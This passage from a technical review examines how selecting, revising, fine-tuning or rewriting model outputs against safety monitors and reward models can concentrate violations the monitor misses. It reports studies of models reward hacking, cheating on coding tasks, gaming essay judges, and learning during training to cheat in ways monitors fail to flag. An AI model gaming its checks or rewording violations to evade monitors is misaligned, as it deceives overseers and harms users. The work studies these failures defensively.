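Gao and colleagues measured the decline with a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model labeled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then selected answers by proxy score and checked what the gold model thought of them. The gold score rose at first and then fell as n grew. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain followed the curve

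d × (α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. They chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, so the gain has disappeared by the time the divergence is four times its value at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which delayed the decline.

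More training data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 labeled comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so squaring that number increases the gain by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that the optimal KL divergence for selection grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so a team with a modest training set should stop at a modest n.

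Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n and a family of similar methods, true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. An operator who finds a peak therefore doesn't need to search for a second one. The theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, since steady improvement is one of the possibilities.

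One of their experiments shows how a small region of bad scores can undermine best-of-n. They generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and altered the scores so that the proxy agreed with the true reward everywhere except near the top, where the order was reversed. Even when the reversal covered just the top 5%, best-of-n fell well behind a more cautious method from about 50 drafts, because with 50 drafts the winner comes from the top 5% of the ranking 92% of the time.

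### Selecting less greedily

The cautious method in that experiment was soft best-of-n. It draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). Setting λ to zero makes every output equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. With a moderate λ, an output with a slightly better score is only slightly more likely to be picked, so one overrated output is not certain to be chosen.

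Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound its effect. If scores run from 0 to R, the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × exp(−λR)).

The expression inside the logarithm is also the maximum factor by which soft best-of-n can multiply any output's frequency. With 16 drafts and λR = 1, this maximum is 2.5, compared with 16 for ordinary best-of-n. It never exceeds exp(λR), which is 2.7 here, however many drafts the model writes.

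Aminian and colleagues also analyze regret, the gap between the true reward a method obtains and the best possible. Their bound for ordinary best-of-n depends on the reward model's largest error on any output. Their bound for soft best-of-n depends on a weighted average of the errors, which gives large errors more weight as λ rises, plus a term proportional to 1/λ for selecting too weakly. A moderate λ can therefore give a better guarantee than either extreme when the reward model is poor. With a perfect reward model, ordinary best-of-n has the better guarantee. These are only upper bounds, so the actual regret could rank the methods differently. But the same pattern appeared in a small experiment on adversarial safety questions, where answers selected with a weak reward model got worse at large n and softer selection reduced the damage.

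Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which replaces the fixed n with a random one. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many drafts. For evenly distributed scores, the output distribution is very close to the one with the highest expected score for its KL divergence, and the operator sets only μ. This score still comes from the proxy, so true reward also rises and then falls if μ is too high.

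All three methods need tuning. Khalaf and colleagues tune them with a procedure called HedgeTune, which requires a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. It searches for the setting at which slightly stronger selection would neither raise nor lower the true reward. In tests on proxies with 44 million parameters, the tuned methods avoided the decline in true reward. For some proxies, the best setting was not to select at all.

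Combining several reward models is a common alternative to softer selection. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that these ensembles reduce over-optimization but don't eliminate it, and that running several reward models takes a lot of compute.

### What carries over to safety monitors

None of these studies selected outputs by a safety monitor's score. The bounds on best-of-n still apply, because they hold for any way of ranking outputs. The theorem about a single turning point also applies, with the probability that an output is compliant in place of true reward. As n increases, the share of compliant outputs may keep rising, or it may peak and then fall.

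The peak's location, as measured with reward models, does not carry over to monitors. Reward models are trained to rank good answers against each other, while a monitor is usually trained to separate violations from everything else. The difference between monitor scores of 0.1 and 0.9 may be reliable, yet the difference between 0.01 and 0.02 may mean very little. Once several drafts have passed comfortably, best-of-n chooses among them based on these small differences. Coarse scores reduce the danger because they produce ties, which are broken at random.

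A simpler objection is that best-of-16 takes more compute. It always generates sixteen drafts, while regenerating needs an average of 1.14 per reply on ordinary prompts. A low harm score also doesn't show that an answer is useful, so the selected draft may just be the blandest.

### Choosing by quality among drafts that passed

A system can use the monitor only as a filter and have a reward model pick the best answer from the drafts that pass. This avoids rewarding ever lower harm scores, but the reward model may still rank violations that the filter missed above compliant answers. In the worked example, the drafts that pass on violation-prone prompts are 35% compliant and 65% violations. With four passing drafts, the system returns a compliant answer 82% of the time if the reward model always ranks compliant answers first, about 1% if it always ranks violations first, and 35% if the choice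 is random.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, tested this arrangement with a real safety monitor. They took 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, write 256 responses to each. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, filtered the responses, and a reward model called Beaver chose among those that passed. The share of chosen responses that a separate classifier judged unsafe rose from 9.1% with one response per prompt to 13.4% with 256. Choosing at random among the responses that passed produced no such increase.

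They then swapped Beaver for another reward model, Skywork, and kept the same drafts and filter decisions. The unsafe share with 256 drafts fell to 6.8%. The filter had passed only unsafe drafts in just 1.6% of cases, so nearly all of the difference came from how the two reward models ranked safe and unsafe answers. A likely reason is that a reward model focused on helpfulness ranks a full answer to a harmful request above a refusal. The choice of quality score can therefore affect safety even though nobody intended the score as a safety measure.

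The problem can occur even when the monitor has a low miss rate. Wachi and colleagues prove that if missed violations dominate the highest quality scores, the probability of choosing one approaches 1 as n grows, however rare they are. In a simulation where missed violations made up 1% of all drafts, their share of the chosen outputs rose from 2.3% with one draft to 99.96% with 8,192. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) similarly argues that the strength of selection should depend on the extreme end of the score distribution as well as on average accuracy.

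Wachi and colleagues also tried a method that limits how far the choice can depart from random. It held down the increase with Beaver, but with Skywork it returned more unsafe responses than plain best-of-n (8.7% against 6.8%). Operators who know that the quality score ranks safe answers higher should use it fully; otherwise, they have good reason to choose at random, or nearly so.

The same effect occurs when selecting robot actions. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model propose several movements at each step of a simulated robot task. A verifier predicted the result of each movement, with errors the researchers had added deliberately. When the system picked the movement with the best task score from those the verifier judged safe, the number of decisions that broke a safety rule rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. The count excludes steps where no candidate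 passed, so part of this rise may come from steps where none of the first five passed but a later one did.

Selection still helped overall in the robot study when the system weighed safety and task scores together. Across all 60 tasks, going from one candidate to 75 reduced the share of runs with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. A perfect verifier would have reduced it to 4.5%, so the verifier's errors eliminated about four-fifths of the possible improvement. Soft selection recovered some of that loss. With one type of error, it reduced the share from 9.5% to 7.2%, although no single setting was best for every type.

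### Fine-tuning on outputs that passed

Selecting a reply when the model is used affects only that reply, but fine-tuning the model on replies that passed also changes its later drafts. Developers do train models on selected outputs. Beirami and colleagues mention, for example, that Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on outputs chosen by best-of-n. Adjusting a prompt until the filter flags fewer replies is a related form of selection.

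Suppose the model in the worked example writes drafts on violation-prone prompts, and the developer fine-tunes it on the drafts that pass, then repeats this twice. Assume that after each round the model produces compliant, overt and paraphrased outputs in the same proportions as its training set, and that their pass rates stay at 95%, 5% and 80%. Each round then multiplies each kind's share by its pass rate divided by that round's average pass rate, as regenerating does.

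| Rounds of fine-tuning | Compliant | Overt violations | Paraphrased violations | Drafts flagged | Harmful exposure if flagged drafts are blocked |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10% | 72% | 18% | 73% | 18% |
| 1 | 35% | 13% | 52% | 25% | 43% |
| 2 | 44% | 1% | 56% | 14% | 45% |
| 3 | 48% | 0% | 52% | 13% | 41% |

Paraphrased violations pass the monitor 80% of the time, and their share of drafts grows only while that is above the average pass rate. At the start the average is 27.5%, because most drafts are overt violations, so paraphrased violations have a large advantage. After one round most overt violations are gone, the average is 75%, and the advantage is small. After two rounds the average is 86%, and the share of paraphrased violations begins to fall as compliant outputs, which pass 95% of the time, replace them. The decline is slow, and it would take 17 rounds to bring them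 below 10% of drafts. On ordinary prompts, where the average starts at 87.5%, their share falls from the first round.

Fine-tuning reduces the share of the model's drafts that are violations from 90% to 52%. But harmful exposure under blocking more than doubles, because the remaining violations are the kind the monitor passes. The flag rate falls from 73% to 13%, so a team that judged the training by its flags would conclude that it had worked very well.

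Even the slow recovery depends on new drafts continuing to pass at the old rates. If the monitor always gives the same text the same verdict, and the model learns exactly which texts passed, every draft will pass after one round. The mix would then stay at 35% compliant and 65% violations, and the monitor would flag nothing. This is the same result as unlimited regeneration, except that switching off the retries would no longer undo it.

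Fine-tuning on the draft with the lowest harm score has a stronger effect. If a model learns to imitate best-of-4 perfectly, choosing the best of four of its drafts is equivalent to choosing the best of sixteen from the original model. Three such rounds are equivalent to best-of-64, which can make an output up to 64 times as frequent.

### Training with a monitor's feedback

Reinforcement learning goes further, because it repeatedly adjusts the model to earn more reward. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score could rise and then fall here too. Divergence from the original model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while under best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. Penalizing divergence had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.

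Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) provide the most direct evidence on monitors in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it collect the reward without solving them. The training penalized answers that a monitor flagged as cheating. Some runs used a real monitor, either a large language model or a classifier that read the model's internal activity. Others used a simulated monitor, which gave the correct verdicts with a random 10%, 30% or 50% of them reversed.

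The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. With the real monitors, the model often learned to cheat in ways that the monitor missed. Interventions with a stronger training signal suppressed more cheating but carried a greater risk of teaching the model to do this. The simulated monitors made random errors, so the model had no pattern to learn. With the 90% monitor, cheating earned about 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, however the model worded its cheating.

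The worked example shows how much the pattern of a monitor's errors can matter. Its monitor classifies 81.5% of the first drafts for violation-prone prompts correctly. Suppose another monitor has the same accuracy on these drafts, but its errors are random. An accuracy test before training could not distinguish the two. After one round of fine-tuning on passed drafts, the compliant share is 35% with the original monitor and 33% with the random one. After three rounds, the shares are 48% and 90%. When errors are random, every kind of violation is equally likely to pass, so compliant outputs gain on all of them in every round.

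Wong and colleagues mention dropping flagged answers from the training data as an alternative to penalizing them. Dropping them is the closest equivalent to fine-tuning on passed outputs. It is probably a weaker signal than a penalty, because it gives cheating no reward but doesn't train the model against it. If so, their finding about signal strength suggests that dropping answers would suppress less cheating than penalizing them, with less risk of the side effect.

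Adding easier training problems, which the model could more often solve honestly, also reduced cheating, both with and without a monitor. A chat service could similarly train on fewer prompts that tend to produce violations, or supply good answers to those prompts, so that the outputs that pass the monitor include something better than well-worded violations.

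## Asking the model to revise its own flagged output

A model asked to revise its own flagged draft may fix the problem, and the revision should then be better than a response generated from scratch. It may also keep the violation and only reword it, making it less overt. How often each happens depends on the model and the request, and probably also on what the system tells the model about the flag.

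### Grades of feedback

Suppose an online shop forbids its chat assistant from promising refunds, because only the returns team can approve them. A customer writes that a kettle stopped working after two weeks, and the model drafts "Sorry about that! We'll refund you in full within five days." The monitor flags the draft, and the system sends it back to the model with one of these messages.

| What the model learns | Message sent with the flagged draft |
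|---|---|
| Only its rejected draft | "Please improve this reply." |
| The fact of a flag | "A filter blocked this reply. Please change it." |
| The rule broken | "Replies must not promise refunds." |
| The monitor's reason | "Blocked for the phrase 'refund you in full'." |
| The monitor's score | "Risk score 0.92. Replies must score below 0.50." |

Products often combine several of these approaches, as *RAIL Guard* does. For software agents, *LEANGUARD* (2026) compares telling the agent which rule its action failed with telling it only that the action did not run.

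A real repair of the kettle reply would be "Sorry about that! Please send us your order number and a photo, and the returns team will decide on a refund within five days." A cosmetic repair would be "Sorry about that! The full price will be back in your account within five days," which makes the same promise as the original. A monitor that relies on the word "refund" would pass the cosmetic repair and might well flag the real one.

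The rule describes what a reply must not do, while the reason and the score describe how the monitor reacted to this one. A model that is told only the rule can remove the promise, but it can't tell which words triggered the flag. If it is told only the offending phrase, the easiest change is to delete that phrase, which may not fix the fault. A score doesn't identify the fault, but over several rounds the model can see which edits lower it. Naming the rule is therefore probably more likely to lead to a real fix than quoting the monitor's evidence, although the evidence is more detailed. This is a guess based on what the messages contain, since none of the studies below compares all five grades.

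### Why the limit on regenerating no longer holds

The 1/p limit on regenerating holds only because every attempt comes from the same distribution. A revised draft comes from a different distribution, the model's outputs given the prompt, the flagged draft and the feedback. How often an output occurs in one distribution doesn't limit how often it occurs in the other.

On the violation-prone prompts in the worked example, a wording that appears in one draft in 10,000 can appear in at most 3.6 replies in 10,000 after regenerating, but after feedback the same wording could be the most likely reply. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) similarly compares best-of-n with changes to a prompt. Limiting a prompt's length gives no useful bound on divergence like the one for best-of-n, because one added line can greatly change the model's behavior.

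The effect of revising therefore has to be measured. To see how much it matters, suppose the system allows one revision of each flagged draft on the violation-prone prompts, then blocks the output if the monitor flags it again. In one invented case, 60% of revised drafts are compliant, 20% are paraphrased violations and 20% are still overt violations. In the other, 20% are compliant, 60% are paraphrased violations and 20% are still overt. The monitor's pass rates are the same as before.

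| Response to a flag | Compliant replies | Violations shown | Blocked | Second drafts that pass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Block | 95 | 180 | 725 | none drawn |
| Regenerate once | 164 | 310 | 526 | 28% |
| Revise once, mostly repairs | 508 | 303 | 189 | 74% |
| Revise once, mostly rewording | 233 | 535 | 232 | 68% |

When most revisions repair the violation, revising produces three times as many compliant replies as one fresh draw and lets through slightly fewer violations. When most only reword it, revising lets through over 200 more violations than a fresh draw. The monitor passes about seven in ten revisions in both cases, so an operator can't tell from the pass rate which case applies.

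Revising can also release more violations than regenerating any number of times. If every revision were a reworded violation, one round of revising would release 760 violations per 1,000 turns, compared with 655 for unlimited regenerating. Even if revising always removed the overt wording, it would release fewer violations than regenerating once only if fewer than 22.5% of the revisions were reworded violations.

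### Essays revised to please a judge

The best-known experiment on self-revision is about writing quality. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) started with 23 college application essays written by people. One instance of a language model judged each essay, giving comments and a score from 1 to 10 against a rubric, and a second instance revised it. They repeated this for five rounds, with GPT-3.5 in both roles and then with GPT-4 in both.

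They also hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to score the essays on the same rubric. Three people scored each essay, and nobody scored two versions from the same sequence of revisions.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores and stayed there, while the human scores fell in the last round. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking, where the evaluator's scores rise during a conversation while the quality people see stagnates or falls, without any retraining of either model. Human and judge scores both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For the other rubric items, human scores stopped improving after one round or fell in the last few.

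Pan and colleagues varied whether the judge model and the author model were each given one or three earlier rounds. When both were given the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, more so with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 did better, in that the human scores also rose in the later rounds, though its judge still overrated the essays.

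Much of the inflation in the judge's scores seems to have come from the judge reading the conversation as well as the essay. When Pan and colleagues had the same model score each essay without the conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. This result fits poorly with their suggestion that author and judge, being the same model, drift toward text that both misjudge, which should have led the model to overrate the essays even without the conversation.

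A safety monitor that checks each reply separately is like the fresh judge, so the study is weaker evidence than its title suggests that revised text will fool such a monitor. It is better evidence against letting a language-model monitor read the earlier drafts and its own feedback before it checks the new draft.

A revision may change very little, as one sequence in Pan and colleagues' paper shows. The judge gave an essay 5 for details, with the comment that it lacked vivid sensory description. The author changed "The wind was howling so loudly" to "The wind howled loudly" and made similar substitutions throughout. The judge then gave the essay 8, with a comment praising its vivid sensory description. Some of that rise may have been noise, because later in the sequence the author returned an essay unchanged and the judge's score for details fell from 9 to 7.

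### Repeated attempts with the score shown

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter et al., 2024) tested whether feedback can lead a model to behavior that it almost never shows otherwise. In its tasks, a model could earn a high reward only by gaming the task, which means scoring well without doing what the user wanted. After each low-scoring attempt, the model saw its reward and a request to reflect on how to improve. GPT-4o-mini never gamed the main task in 10,000 separate single attempts, but it did so in 2% of the sequences with feedback. For other models the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97%, and the more capable models needed fewer rounds of feedback to game the task.

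Here the 1/p limit fails. Zero successes in 10,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate of at most about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, reaching a 2% success rate would take more than 60 independent attempts, far more than the sequences contained. So the feedback changed what the model wrote, since extra tries alone cannot explain the result.

The design makes the result look worse than it would be after a typical flag. An honest attempt could never score well, so every instruction to do better pushed the model toward gaming the score. In the kettle example, an honest revision can pass, at least if the monitor is good. The design more closely resembles a prompt for which every full answer breaks the rule and only some form of refusal complies.

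### Later studies on newer models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication of the essay experiment with current models and people scoring every round. Several newer studies cover parts of the experiment.

*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this kind of revision. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted patent applications, and a separate model judged them on five qualities. Before each revision, GPT-5.6 Sol received the judge's report in some runs, and only its own draft and a request to improve it in others. With the fastest reasoning setting, the judge's average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 by the fourth round with the report, and to 6.33 without it. With a slower setting, it rose from 6.26 to 7.18 with the report, and to 6.73 without it.

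Half or more of each gain therefore came from the lowest grade of feedback. The rest, about 0.4 points, came from telling the author what the judge had objected to, and this part might only reflect fitting to the judge. A patent attorney also scored 22 of the drafts, but Koike-Akino and colleagues do not report those scores round by round, so they can't be used to check this. The attorney and the judge agreed fairly well overall (a correlation of 0.72) but hardly at all on the strength of the legal claims (0.10), and the judge's scores averaged 1.85 points higher.

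*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports a similar rise for research papers. Papers that model reviewers had rejected scored about 0.3 points higher when models reviewed them again after revisions based on the first reviews. Only papers with low first scores were revised, so some would have scored higher the second time without any changes. Some flagged drafts would likewise get a better verdict without revision if the monitor's verdicts vary from one reading to the next.

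*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of benefit and harm together, using programming tasks. It altered the tests for a set of tasks to contradict the written instructions, which the models had been told to put first. A program could then pass only by violating those instructions. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions with feedback on failed tests raised the honest pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the altered tasks from 33% to 38%. If one cheat did as much harm as one honest success did good, feedback would be worthwhile as long as fewer than three in eight tasks were impossible to pass honestly. If a cheat did ten times as much harm, the limit would be about one in 18.

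Zhong and colleagues also let the models stop and flag the task for a person. With this option, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. A chat service can easily do something similar by adding to its feedback that a polite refusal with a safe alternative is an acceptable revision.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had newer models play ten word games in a row with full memory of the earlier ones. GPT-5-codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often began to cheat only after several games, and a model that had cheated once nearly always did so again. Memory of the earlier games may have encouraged the cheating, but a first cheat would also tend to come late if each game had a small, independent chance of one, and runs by models that cheat readily would raise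 the repeat rate. A comparison with memory switched off would have separated these explanations.

Cosmetic changes can greatly raise a judge's scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in commercial use in which one model rewrites another's standing instructions to raise those scores. In one run, the new instructions filled every explanation with the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in finding actual defects did not change. The system changed instructions that apply to many cases rather than revising one reply, but the judge's pass rate was as misleading as the monitor's would be in the refund example.

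The same system also sends a reviewer's objections back to the model that proposed a change, for up to three attempts. Wahi warns that a change accepted on the third attempt may be an improvement or may only be better tailored to the reviewer. Of 13 changes that automatic checks rejected or reversed, six had the reviewer's approval but made measured performance worse.

### The case for giving feedback

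Many violations come from error or oversight. The model may not have been given the shop's refund rule, or may have missed it in a long set of instructions. Regenerating the output without the monitor's verdict then repeats the mistake, because the model still lacks the information the verdict contains.

Wahi's own system had a fault of this kind. The written guidance let a model add up to three examples per change, but an automatic check rejected any change with more than one. A model that followed the guidance could therefore fail the check on every attempt. Telling the model the real limit fixes the problem, and the model has no misbehavior to disguise.

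A judge's feedback can also improve answers when a different model grades them. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a judge picked one to three faults from a fixed list of eight and wrote advice on them, the answering model revised once, and a different model graded the result. On medical questions, the grade improved in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points depending on which model acted as judge. Gains in every setting are hard to explain as the answering model catering to the judge's preferences, since the judge didn't do the grading. However, the grader was still a model, and the test measured quality, so it doesn't show how well revision would fix a safety violation.

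Revising also has two practical advantages. It keeps the rest of a long report that has one bad sentence, whereas regenerating discards the whole report and may introduce new faults. And when the flag is a false alarm, a change of wording is what the operator wants. On ordinary prompts in the worked example, the monitor flags 45 compliant drafts, and a cosmetic edit could get them past the monitor without harming anyone.

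How much a retry without feedback wastes depends on how good a fresh attempt would be. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), agents that tried again with no memory of their failures raised their success rate from 36% to 50%. Feedback helped the next attempt more, but that advantage did not always last, and the memory-free retries solved some problems that attempts guided by past failures missed. On ordinary prompts, a fresh attempt usually produces a compliant reply that passes the monitor, so feedback adds little. Feedback can help most on violation-prone prompts, but rewording also does the most harm there, so the case for feedback depends on whether the model mostly repairs or mostly rewords its output on those prompts.

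If the problem is that the model lacked the rule, a simpler remedy than revision is to add the rule to the prompt and generate a new draft, without showing the model the flagged draft or the monitor's evidence. This gives the model what it needs for an honest answer without revealing which wording failed. Adding the rule still changes the distribution that the new draft comes from, so an operator would have to measure the effect of this method too.

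### An experiment to separate repair from rewording

None of these studies had people check whether revision removed the violation from replies that a safety monitor had flagged. A company could run this check on its own logs.

The experiment would start with flagged drafts that people have confirmed as violations, sampled separately from ordinary prompts and from prompts that tend to produce violations. Each draft would be randomly assigned one treatment, such as regenerating it from the same prompt, regenerating it with the rule added to the prompt, or revising it with one of the five grades of feedback. People who don't know which treatment was used would then judge every second draft, including those the monitor flagged again.

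A verdict of compliant or not is enough for the main result, but finer labels would help explain it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) has a useful set for judging revisions, including "superficial fix", for a reply that acknowledges the feedback without making the requested change, and "regression", for one that fixes the fault but breaks something else. The shop would need to extend "superficial fix" to replies that reword the promise but still make it.

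The main measure is the share of confirmed violations whose replacement is still a violation but passes the monitor. If quoting the monitor's reason to the model raises this share above that of a fresh draw, but naming the rule does not, the details of the flag are helping the model reword violations so that the monitor misses them. About 290 drafts per treatment would usually be enough to distinguish a share of 20% from one of 30%.

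A second monitor for the same rule, built differently and never used for feedback, would add a check that takes less work than having people read the drafts. Real repairs should raise the pass rate on both monitors, while rewording that suits only the first should raise it mainly there. If both monitors miss the same violations, rewording will pass both, so the second monitor can reduce the number of drafts people read, but people still need to read some.

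## Rewriting by a separate step, and what end-to-end comparisons found

A system can also hand the flagged draft to a separate rewriter, usually a smaller model instructed to produce something safe. The rewriter may not share the first model's tendency to break the rule on a particular prompt. The same monitor checks its text, so it adds a violation only when it writes one that the monitor misses. On the violation-prone prompts in the worked example, 18% of fresh drafts from the original model are violations that the monitor misses, so regenerating once adds about 130 violations to the 180 that get through when the system just blocks flagged drafts. If only 2% of a rewriter's outputs were such violations, it would add about 15.

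### The steps of a rewrite pipeline

Hu and colleagues tested a rewrite pipeline on the benchmark described earlier. It has five steps.

1. The model answers the user and the filter checks the answer. If it passes, the user sees it unchanged.
2. If the filter flags the answer, a router reads the user's prompt and decides whether the replacement should be a safe answer or a refusal. It also assigns the request to a subject area, or domain.
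3. The router's two decisions and the filter's category of harm together select one of several instruction prompts.
4. The rewriter follows that prompt and writes the replacement.
5. The same filter checks the replacement once. If it passes, the user sees it. If not, the user gets a standard block message, with no further attempt.

The rewriter in this pipeline writes each refusal for the specific request instead of using a stock sentence. Ideally, it names the problem and suggests a safe alternative.

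Hu and colleagues compared eleven versions with different routers, rewriters and prompts. They selected a version that uses the small model Qwen3-4B as the rewriter and probes as the router. Probes are small classifiers applied to a language model's internal activity. Routing and rewriting took 0.47 seconds on average, compared with 13.8 seconds when a language model did the routing. Only flagged replies are delayed.

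Other designs change some of these steps. *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the rewriter the text of the policies that the flagged draft appears to break. If the new version also fails, the rewriter tries again with an updated list of policies. After a set number of failed attempts, the system shows a refusal. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) generates new text only when the model has refused a request that looks harmless. If the model has answered a request that looks harmful, *RISA* substitutes a fixed refusal. As long as it judges requests correctly, it therefore generates new text only where a violation is least likely.

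### Blocking and rewriting on the same replies

Human annotators labeled every reply in the Microsoft benchmark of 1,250 turns, including the rewrites. Hu and colleagues also ran a public test on 5,654 user prompts from the ToxicChat dataset. GPT-5 wrote the replies, a small public classifier served as the filter, and language models graded the results.

| Benchmark | What follows a flag | Usefulness | Harmful exposure | Turns blocked |
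|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | Nothing (no filter) | 94.00% | 3.68% | 0% |
| Microsoft | Block | 85.68% | 2.40% | 9.60% |
| Microsoft | Rewrite | 95.04% | 2.40% | 0.24% |
| ToxicChat | Nothing (no filter) | 95.79% | 1.33% | 0% |
| ToxicChat | Block | 92.55% | 0.62% | 4.07% |
| ToxicChat | Rewrite | 95.99% | 0.62% | 0.50% |

In the Microsoft benchmark, users saw the same 30 harmful replies under blocking and under rewriting, because the filter had never flagged them. Of the 120 flagged replies, the pipeline replaced 117 and blocked three, and the annotators judged all 117 replacements safe and relevant.

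Most of the gain from rewriting came from undoing the filter's mistakes. Blocking discarded 120 replies, of which 104 were already safe and relevant. Rewriting those 120 instead produced 117 safe and relevant replies. Compared with no filter, filtering and rewriting together produced 13 more useful replies and 16 fewer harmful ones. A filter with fewer false alarms would have achieved much of this without a rewriter.

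The public test followed the same pattern. Blocking lost 183 useful replies, and rewriting produced 194. The pipeline showed 202 replacements for the 230 flagged replies, and the graders judged none of the replacements harmful. The filter had been trained on about half of the prompts, but the results on the other half were nearly identical.

### The evidence on reworded violations

None of the rewriter's 120 new texts exposed a user to a new violation, even though the filter that checked them had already missed 65% of the harmful replies it saw. If rewriting mainly helped violations get past the filter, harmful exposure should have been higher than under blocking.

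The likely explanation is that the rewriter seldom wrote violations, so the weak filter had few to miss. Screening also could barely change the mix of text, because the filter passed 97.5% of the rewrites. By the 1/p limit, any kind of text could be at most 1.03 times as frequent among the rewrites shown as among those written. And because each flag leads to one rewrite, not a continuing conversation, the in-context reward hacking seen in the essay experiment cannot build up.

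The 117 successes out of 117 are weaker evidence than they appear, because 104 of the flagged drafts contained no violation for the rewrite to preserve and only 16 did. With no failures in 16 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as 17% (the one-sided 95% limit), close to the 18% for a fresh draft on the violation-prone prompts. The public test adds 40 flagged replies that the graders considered harmful, also with no failures. Pooling all 56 cases would lower the limit to about 5%, but Hu and colleagues had checked that grader against human labels only on prompts, not on rewrites.

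Equal exposure in the two arrangements also doesn't prove that they are equally safe, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Rewriting produced no harmful replacements in 120 flagged turns, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.5%, which would add about 0.24 percentage points to the exposure of 2.40%.

The benchmark also seems to contain few prompts that tend to produce violations, though one draft per prompt is limited evidence. GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote the replies, and both usually handle harmful requests safely. Annotators labeled 618 of the prompts harmful, and 581 of those (94%) received a harmless reply. The prompts were single English messages that annotators wrote by hand, so the study doesn't cover long conversations in which a user keeps pressing after a refusal. The study gives good reason to expect few reworded violations when an over-sensitive filter flags a well-behaved model's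 replies, but it has only 16 cases relevant to a model that mostly produces violations on some topic.

### Rewriters tuned to pass the filter

Hu and colleagues optimized the rewriter's instruction prompts with GEPA, in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt based on its scores. In the public pipeline, most of the score came from passing the same filter that later screened the rewrites. Passing added 0.6, relevance up to 0.3, and harmlessness, judged separately, up to 0.1.

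On their own, these weights would favor a missed violation over a false alarm. A fully relevant reply that passed the filter but scored zero for harmlessness would get 0.9, while a harmless and equally relevant reply that the filter flagged would get 0.4. A heavy penalty for outputs judged "reliably harmful" corrects this, so the safety of the tuning depends mainly on the penalty and the judge that triggers it. Borderline violations, which the judge rates inconsistently, are the most likely to escape the penalty.

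Comparing the eleven versions gives some idea of what the tuning did. Three used hand-written prompts and eight used tuned ones, all on the same 120 flagged replies. An automatic grader judged the results.

| Rewrite prompts | Versions | Rewrites attempted | Still flagged | Shown and graded harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hand-written | 3 | 360 | 24 (6.7%) | 1 |
| Tuned against the filter | 8 | 960 | 51 (5.3%) | 6 |

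Hand-written prompts already got 93% of rewrites past the filter, and tuning the prompts barely changed that rate. Harmful rewrites were about twice as common with the tuned prompts (6 in 909 shown, against 1 in 336), but these counts are far too small to support a conclusion, and the versions also differed in their routers and rewriters. An operator with a similar filter could skip the tuning, lose very little usefulness, and have one less reason to distrust the final check.

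PolicyMem relies on its monitor much more heavily. Bei and colleagues have the rewriter produce several candidates for each flagged response, keep those that the monitor scores as clearly safe, and fine-tune the rewriter on the highest-scoring one. They then train it further on pairs of candidates to prefer the one the monitor accepts over the one it rejects. The same monitor, unchanged throughout, screens the finished rewriter's output. This is best-of-n on a monitor's score followed by fine-tuning, which can concentrate the monitor's errors, as discussed in the section on selection.

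The monitor's own pass rate would be a poor measure of such a system, because the system is trained to raise it. Bei and colleagues also had a language model score the rewrites on safety, preserved information and helpfulness. Their rewriter generally had the best overall scores of the systems compared, and it did well on three benchmarks not used in its training. This suggests it learned more than how to pass its monitor, although the language model that scored the rewrites may miss some of the same problems the monitor does.

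### What the rewrites left out

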